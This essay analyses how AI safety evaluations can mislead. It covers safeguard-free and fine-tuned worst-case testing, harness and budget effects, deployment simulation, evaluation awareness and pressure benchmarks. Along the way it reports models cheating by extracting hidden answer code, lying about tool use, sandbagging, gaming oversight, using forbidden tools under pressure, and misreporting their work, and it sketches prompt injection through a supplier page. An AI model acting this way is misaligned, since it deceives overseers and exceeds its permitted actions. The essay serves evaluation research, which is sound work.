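A model can score far below its ability in the configuration tested. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from August 2025, on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored 0% because it refused to answer, so its score did not show how much it knew. Human experts scored about 20%. After the researchers trained the model to stop refusing and to do better at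 biology, it scored higher than the experts.

Specialised evaluators therefore try to get a version with fewer safeguards, often called a "helpful-only" model, which attempts whatever anyone asks. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test models both with and without safeguards, because each result changes what the other one means:

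| | The safeguarded model refuses reliably | The safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Probably safe to sell or to release openly | Perhaps safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Perhaps safe to sell with restricted access, if the developer can keep the model from thieves | Unsafe to deploy in any form until the safeguards improve |

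A company's refusal tests help it choose between the columns. They can't tell it which row the model belongs in.

Even the choice of column may have to change, because people keep inventing jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that simply rephrasing a harmful request can get past safety training.

Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers' reports in early 2025 and found that few covered both kinds of test, and that outside evaluators mostly worked with safeguarded models. Labels were also unreliable. Meta described some of its cyber tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests. Access has since improved in at least one case. For METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided both the final model and a version METR calls "railfree", which presumably had fewer safeguards.

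### One model, very different scores

Harmless tasks show more clearly how much the rest of the configuration matters, because refusals don't interfere. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, the model scored 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another. ARC Prize published both results on the same day.

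The difference lies mainly in memory. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, a process known as compaction. ARC Prize repeated the test with different settings for how much the model reasons:

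| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored 34 points higher under the second harness with reasoning effort set to none than under the first at maximum effort. Higher spending doesn't explain the gap either, since the 62.7% run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% run about $19,000.

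OpenAI had found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game afresh while losing its record of what it had tried. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

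ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, because models from different developers can be compared fairly only under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a misleading comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely. The two scores came from different harnesses, and TNW, a technology news site, had made the same mistake in its own coverage. A harness that is ideal for ranking models can also be a poor guide to the most that any of them can do, so someone assessing danger has to be careful not to read a Standard score as a model's limit.

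A spending limit can have a similar effect. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 mathematical problems, all unsolved in August 2026, for which a model has to produce a proof that software can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them with one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Epoch AI then made further attempts with bigger budgets and varied set-ups, and the total rose to five. The first run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

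Each solution to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so a test with a $300 limit would have stopped every one of those successful attempts before it finished. The extra money didn't help with the other problems, none of which the model solved in 172 attempts. Epoch AI also changed the agent's set-up between attempts, so the budget may not fully explain the three new solutions.

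The scoring rules can matter as much as the budget. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol made this hard to measure because it cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on what it does with such attempts:

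- If it counts them as failures, its usual method, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense if the aim is to measure how often a model completes tasks within the rules, but it doesn't show that the model would have failed if it had followed them. Extracting hidden code from a test environment is also a skill that a cyber evaluator would want to know about. METR instead used other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of others in software and research tasks.

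### How a model gains ability after its test

People keep finding better ways to use a model after its developer has finished training it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much these methods improve a model's capabilities. It covers five kinds of improvement: tools, better prompts, software that organises the model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller set of material.

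To compare improvements on different benchmarks, they converted each into a "compute-equivalent gain":

1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C, add the improvement, and measure its score.
2. Estimate the amount of training computation, C′, that a model would need to reach the same score without the improvement.
3. Divide the second amount by the first, to get C′/C.

For example, researchers taught a fairly small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. On those tests, learning to use tools was therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training computation, yet the fine-tuning took only about 0.1% of the computation used in the original training. Most of the improvements in the survey were worth more than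 a fivefold increase, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original computation.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. Each gain is also specific to a task, so a gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't imply the same gain on other tasks. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models before testing them, which is another reason not to apply the 2023 ratios to current systems.

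AISI's more recent *More compute, more capability* measures how performance changes when testers let a model use more tokens on each task. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. (AISI's horizon is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, so it isn't comparable with METR's.)

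AISI finds that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, from thousands for a minute's work to billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 20-hour cyber range, no model succeeded with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. The ability to carry out a harmful project over several days would be among the first that a test with a small token budget fails to detect.

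Larger token budgets bring diminishing returns. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes a little over four doublings, and another gain of about the same size would require raising the budget to a billion tokens. Testers can run out of money while the score is still rising. AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of scores against budgets so that readers can see whether the score had levelled off by the end of the test.

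Larger budgets don't help with every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model in AISI's study levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. Wallace and colleagues similarly found that in biology, having many copies of a model vote on each answer brought no improvement. This is mildly reassuring about written biological advice, but it may not apply to an agent connected to laboratory equipment, which could use experimental results to correct itself.

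Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers leave a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider hazardous. Some developers have adopted the idea, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one of them a score of only 25% for explaining how it allows for later improvements. According to the review, the developer should explain which improvements it tried and how it forecast future ones. The size of the buffer is hard to judge without that information. AISI's sevenfold difference came from changing only the token limit, not the tools or training.

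### Training a model to find its worst case

A developer can make some later improvements itself before release instead of guessing at them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, since anyone who downloaded the model would be free to retrain it. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI argues that rigorous tests of an open-weight model should cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make.

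Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while largely preserving its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using a terminal to run commands.

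The training substantially improved the model's results in biology, with most of the improvement coming from removing refusals and using the browser better. The retrained model outperformed experts on the questions that the released model had refused. It also came close to OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold, beating it by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and doing worse on the others. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that weakness.

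The cyber version hardly improved. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model had never refused the cyber tasks, and browsing rarely helped. The retrained model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. No model in the comparison completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Many failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too early.

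OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach the High threshold in either field, and OpenAI released the model. This test is much better evidence than a refusal score, because the researchers tried to do what an attacker would do and had better training software than most attackers. But its result is also a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker could also wait, because the software that people can wrap around the downloaded model keeps improving even though the model itself stays the same.

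The researchers didn't retrain the other open models they used for comparison, so they understated the worst that people could already do with those models. They also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to existing models, because many small steps could add up to a dangerous level of capability without any single release looking like a large advance.

### What changes after the company's own test

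Deployers also change configurations, usually for ordinary commercial reasons such as making an agent sound friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied how this affects a model's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the study as an example of a problem that benchmarks can miss.

The researchers fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on real conversations in which they had rewritten the AI's replies to sound warmer. They then asked the original and warm models the same questions about facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their headline finding is that warm models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors. The average increase was smaller on plain questions, at 7.4 points, and rose to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.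 Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief.

Standard tests showed almost no sign of these errors. Four of the five warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and on a mathematics benchmark, while the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and the accuracy of these versions mostly held steady or improved. The warm style, rather than retraining itself, therefore seems to have caused the errors.

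In the study, a change of tone, which few companies would think of as a safety matter, altered the models' behaviour in ways that the usual benchmarks did not detect. A company that fine-tunes its agent therefore can't assume that the model's published scores still apply. The study measured ordinary mistakes, and the warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, so it gives no reason to think that a friendlier agent is more useful to someone planning an attack.

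A developer may also change the configuration, possibly without warning the company, by replacing the model behind a product name, adjusting a filter or altering a default setting. AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. If the procurement agent passed 29 of 30 scenarios in March, the replacement model might pass 29 of 30 in June but fail a different one. A change of settings could also make the agent markedly more capable, as retained reasoning did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Where the developer offers a fixed version, the company can stay on it until it has tested the next one. It also needs to repeat some tests on a schedule, because it may not be able to see changes to the developer's filters.

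Adding a connector, which links an agent to another system such as email or a database, changes what the agent can do even if the model stays the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a company may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions and components now in use, and that gaps in testing can weaken control without any increase in capability. The paper uses K_relevant for the behaviours and capabilities that matter in a given setting and K_assessed for those that testers have adequately examined. A new connector immediately adds to K_relevant, but K_assessed stays the same until somebody runs more tests.

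The number of tool combinations grows quickly. An agent with ten tools has 45 pairs, and an eleventh tool adds ten more. Suppose the laboratory company connects its procurement agent to email. The agent could already read suppliers' web pages, so an instruction hidden on one of those pages could now lead it to send messages in the company's name. Testing the web search and email tools separately would miss this. The company can't test every combination, but it can start with those in which one tool brings in text from outside and another takes an action that is hard to reverse.

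### Whether only the deployed version matters

A company could object that its employees will never use a helpful-only model or a version that someone has retrained on specialist biology. They will use the procurement agent, with its refusals, filters and $2,000 limit, so on this view the company should test only that agent.

The objection holds for the agent's own users as long as its safeguards work. A test without safeguards would overstate what a technician can ordinarily get from the agent, and it would not show the company whether the purchasing limit works. Testing the deployed configuration is the right way to decide whether this company should use this agent.

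When someone gets around a model's safeguards or uses the model elsewhere, how much help they can get depends on the model's underlying abilities, which a test of the safeguarded version may not show. A technician may find a jailbreak. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Customers can sometimes alter a model through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Bowen and colleagues complained in 2025 that Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models on any data, while its published tests of dangerous capabilities covered only the safeguarded versions.

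An open-weight model has no single deployed configuration. The developer's own version might be well protected, but the developer's tests provide no information about the copies that others have downloaded and changed. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* concludes that a developer who can't put a limit on what others will get out of a model has a rational case for restricting access to it. A developer that plans to release the weights instead has to do its hardest testing before the release.

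## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Even if the laboratory company tests exactly the agent it plans to deploy, with the same model, tools and settings, the agent could behave differently with real scientists than it did with testers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "evaluation gap" to mean the poor match between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how useful or risky they turn out to be. According to the report, many common tests are out of date, some have leaked into models' training data, and many cover only a narrow set of tasks.

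Safety test results are also hard to generalise from because testers choose prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI builds some of its tests from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the error rates are not representative of average use. If an agent mishandles 5% of a set of especially hard requests, a company can't work out from that how often it will mishandle requests in ordinary use.

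### Putting a new model into old conversations

OpenAI has tried to close this gap by letting an unreleased model continue real conversations that people had with an earlier one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. To forecast how a new model X will behave, using conversations with an older model Y, they do the following:

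1. They pick conversations with Y at random, keep each one up to a message from the user, and delete everything after it. Software first removes information that could identify the user.
2. X writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches X's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour on the resulting list, a grading model with fixed instructions counts how often it occurs. That rate, written *r*(X → Y), is the forecast of *r*(X), the rate after release.
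5. If the company releases X, the same grader goes through real conversations with X, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The method simulates only one reply per conversation. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. It may help more with forecasting misuse, because someone who wants dangerous help will try again after a refusal.

The researchers applied the method to four ChatGPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as help with violent crimes or encouragement of a user's delusions, and most of the other nine involve honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the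 outcomes, but they had improved the simulation after the model's release, so these were not strictly pre-deployment forecasts either.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the kinds of harmful content that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. None of the models had failed any of those prompts, so the test could not detect a change. The gap was narrower when smaller changes were included, with the simulation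 correct in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

The forecast rates also correlated with the real ones at 0.91 across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour. The researchers calculated this on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But the real rates ranged from less than one to more than 300 incidents per 100,000 replies, so any method that predicts far more invented facts than extremist content will get a high correlation.

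A harder comparison is with the simplest possible forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. These are five of the forecasts, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
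| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average depends heavily on the scoring rule. If a method forecasts a rate *p*, and the grader then finds *K* incidents in *N* replies, the method's score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

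A lower score is better, because it means the forecast made the real outcome less surprising. The scoring rule is standard, but it gives common misbehaviours far more influence than rare ones, and someone worried about mass harm would want roughly the opposite weighting. The bad forecast for fabricated facts worsened the simulation's score by more than the whole gap between it and the simple forecast. The simulation's perfect forecast for violent wrongdoing changed the score only about a fiftieth as much.

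The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had searched for something. The researchers measure errors by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, which here gives 35.2 ÷ 1.7, or about 21. Assuming the rate had not changed from GPT-5.2 would have given an error of only about threefold. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between their simulation software and the software behind ChatGPT, which they say they have since addressed. They estimate that with a perfect match, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The audit in step 3 did better, since it would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, though this is only one success with a fairly common behaviour.

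Violent wrongdoing is the study's closest category to catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's simulation predicted its rate exactly for GPT-5.4, but for GPT-5.2 it predicted 6.2 incidents per 100,000 replies, about a quarter of the real rate of 24.9. The category includes everything from assault upwards, with no separate category for weapons that could kill many people. A simulation of this size can measure something that happens 16 times in 100,000 replies, but it would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

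### Conversations that no enterprise agent had

The forecasts describe people chatting with ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. A company building a procurement agent on an OpenAI model would normally use the API, so the 92% and the 0.91 include no conversations with such agents. The researchers also excluded temporary chats, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files. The last exclusion matters here because scientists will often attach files when they ask the procurement agent for advice.

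Tool use also makes agents harder to simulate. One run can include hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and systems that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI's own employees. The simulating model could consult four sources to make its responses realistic:

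- the original run, so that an identical command could get the identical result, including any breakdowns
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run some commands for real
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The researchers then showed a judge model the real and simulated endings of the same run and asked it to identify the real one. Without the four sources, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, the rate was 49.5%, almost exactly what guessing would produce.

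This is impressive, but GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the runs, and a different judge might notice clues that it missed. Realistic runs also don't guarantee accurate forecasts. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality, but for GPT-5.5 the paper gives forecasts without comparing them with what happened after release. OpenAI has kept using the approach, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra got roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

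A deployer might be able to use this method too. If the laboratory company has used its procurement agent for a year, it could replay old requests to a new model, with another model simulating the suppliers' websites, and compare the orders. The researchers didn't try this with a customer's records, but one experiment suggests that even imperfect data can help. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three newer models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, while guessing would be right half the time. The company's own records should resemble its future use much more closely than WildChat resembles recent ChatGPT use. But if everyone who used the agent last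 year was honest, replaying their requests won't show how the new model responds to a dishonest user.

### Tests that look like tests

A model can often tell that it is in a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. The term also covers cases in which a model states that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to read each finished run and decide whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. They also used a monitor to search the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before answering, its "chain of thought", for statements that it was in a test of its alignment. A second monitor looked for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or supervise it.

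| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy calls the run a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons about grading or supervision | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations, probably because real users had written the prompts. The traditional tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests also resembled tests, because the users were doing school assignments or trying out what the model could do.

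A company's own test scenarios could be just as easy to recognise as tests. For example, they might include consecutive orders for $1,999 and $2,001, which real scientists rarely place, or a supplier called "Test Vendor 3".

The first row of the table shows how well a model can recognise a test when asked about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while answering the original prompt. The other two rows may undercount recognition, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The rate at which GPT-5.2 noticed the tests is probably between the 100% in the first row and the much lower rates in its reasoning.

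A model's written reasoning may also be getting less useful as evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

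### When recognising a test changes the result

Recognising a test distorts a model's result only if the model would otherwise have acted differently. A model that recognises a mathematics exam still has to do the mathematics, so its score may be accurate. Similarly, an agent may refuse a tester's request to order a pathogen just as it would refuse a real technician's. OpenAI makes this distinction in its system card for Astra, where it reserves the term "oversight gaming" for cases in which the model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean.

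There is experimental evidence that recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises work by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who "steered" models by adjusting their internal activity to strengthen or weaken their awareness of being tested. This changed how the models behaved on safety matters, but the size and even the direction of the change differed from model to model. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as assuming that every model's true refusal rate is five points lower than its measured one.

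Other researchers built a "model organism", a model trained to have a particular trait so that they can study it. This model adds type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it classifies its situation as a test, and leaves them out in deployment. When the researchers steered it towards classifying its situation as deployment, it used fewer type hints. This shows that a model can behave differently in tests and in use, but not how often that happens when nobody has trained the model to do so.

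Williams and colleagues provide some evidence from a model without this training. Monitors that read GPT-5.2's reasoning and actions judged that awareness of being tested influenced its decisions more often in traditional alignment tests than in the simulated conversations. The evidence depends on the monitors' judgement, because the researchers could not run the same test on a model that was unaware of being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that evaluation awareness has distorted some existing evaluations, but says it is unclear how reliably future systems will be able to recognise well-designed ones.

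Misuse tests could lead a company to think a model's refusals are stronger or weaker than they are. A model that notices a test may refuse more often than it would in use, or it may comply more freely because it assumes that a test can't hurt anyone. A model could also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous capabilities, which would make it look less capable than it is.

### What an agent does under pressure

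Evaluation awareness is an especially serious problem for tests of propensity, because a model that recognises it is being tested may choose differently. *PropensityBench*, a large test of this kind presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, measures whether an agent will use a forbidden tool when the permitted one stops working.

Each scenario gives the agent a job in cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security, or "self-proliferation", which includes copying itself and acquiring resources. The agent has two tools that would both complete the task, one safe and one harmful. The instructions explicitly forbid the agent to use the harmful tool and describe the damage it would cause. The tools are simulated, so the result depends on which one the agent chooses rather than on any real skill with pathogens or exploits.

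The agent first gathers the information it needs. It then tries the safe tool, which always fails. An error message explains that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so the agent has nothing to fix. The test then sends up to 12 increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. Each run applies one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, a financial loss, a shortage of resources or a threat to the agent's own survival. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or has resisted every message. The benchmark pairs each of its 979 scenarios with all six kinds of pressure, giving 5,874 tasks.

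Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% for choosing the harmful tool, the highest of the models discussed in detail, and OpenAI's o3 scored the lowest. All the models chose the harmful tool much more often under pressure. Replacing the tools' harmful-sounding names with innocent ones also raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%. In one scenario, the researchers changed "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode" but kept the tool's function and the warning about its consequences the same.

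The renaming result is the more useful one for a company, because commercial software rarely gives a dangerous function a frightening name. If the procurement agent has a tool called "quick_approve" that skips the safety officer, a written warning may not be enough to stop the agent from using it. The company could run a small version of the same test in a sandbox by making its approval service fail while a tester sends the agent increasingly impatient messages. If the agent misused the tool, the company could remove it.

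The 79.0% does not estimate how often Gemini would do this at work. In most workplaces, an agent whose tool breaks can ask for help or wait for a repair, but in these tests it can finish only by using the forbidden tool. A run counts against the model even if it used that tool only after the last and most extreme message. The scenarios may also look artificial. Language models wrote them from the researchers' outlines and human experts reviewed them, and one of the six kinds of pressure itself involves evaluation awareness. A model that suspects it is being tested might be more careful than usual, or it might treat the simulated pathogen as harmless.

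The benchmark also provides little evidence about misuse. In its threat model, the harm comes from the agent itself, which has no malicious aim and is trying to complete its task. None of the scenarios involves a person trying to build a weapon. The results are therefore mainly relevant to unsanctioned actions by the agent. They apply to malicious users only to the extent that the same urgent messages would work for someone pretending to be a senior manager.

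### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex that October because internal tests had found problems with unsanctioned actions. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

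According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the same model had become less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance an agent's persistence against its respect for limits. A company that tested GPT-6.1 Astra only for task success might well have preferred it to its predecessor.

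OpenAI's decision not to release the model is good evidence that a test before release can find a serious fault and that a developer will sometimes act on it at a commercial cost. It provides much less evidence about how well tests predict behaviour in use. OpenAI's safety head said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original press report did not identify them. Because OpenAI never released the model, nobody can compare its failures in tests with its behaviour among ordinary users, which is the last step of a deployment simulation. The faults that OpenAI described also concern an agent that does more than its user wants, whereas someone planning an attack would be better served by one that did exactly what they wanted.

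Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so a similar score from a newer model means that developers are losing ground. That may be too pessimistic, since awareness doesn't always change behaviour, but OpenAI does have less reason to trust the same score from a model that is more likely to recognise that it is being tested.

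## How many trials it takes to see a rare failure, and what a pass is worth

An agent that behaves the same in tests as in use can still pass because the testers ran too few trials. If it fails once in 1,000 requests, a tester who tries 30 has a 97% chance of seeing no failures.

### What a clean run rules out

Let *p* be the probability that an agent fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the one for which

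(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 1,800 | 0.17% | 1,660 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first two rows match a single test suite and all the suites combined in Tuan and Sanyal's pilot. The larger number makes the testing look more thorough than it was, because no single agent was tested on all 1,800 scenarios.

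An agent that passes 1,800 trials without a failure may never fail, but the company can't rule out a failure rate as high as 0.17%, the upper limit. At the laboratory company's 15,600 requests a year, that rate would mean 26 failures.

An agent that fails one of 30 scenarios still clears the 95% pass mark that Tuan and Sanyal propose. But that one failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 14.9%, so the company could be approving an agent that succeeds only about 85% of the time.

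### One failure in ten million

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in every 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

(The match with the limit for 30 scenarios is a coincidence.) Testers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Any one user is unlikely to encounter such a failure, but a large service would have about 100 of them in every billion conversations.

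Testers also have to notice a rare failure when it occurs. For their forecast of GPT-5.4's behaviour, Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled replies. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds. To meet that standard, a misbehaviour has to appear an average of 20 times in the sample, or about once in 35,000 replies. Meeting the same standard for a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would require 200 million conversations.

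### When 1,800 trials are worth 30

These limits hold only if the trials are independent and resemble what the agent will meet in use. Trials are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another.

Scenarios written from templates often break this condition. Suppose the laboratory company writes 30 templates and fills each with 60 combinations of product, price and scientist. If the agent's success depends only on the template, the company has tested 30 things 60 times each, and the upper limit is still 9.5%.

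The variants of a template will usually be only partly alike. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,800 trials count as about 260 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.17% to roughly 1.1%.

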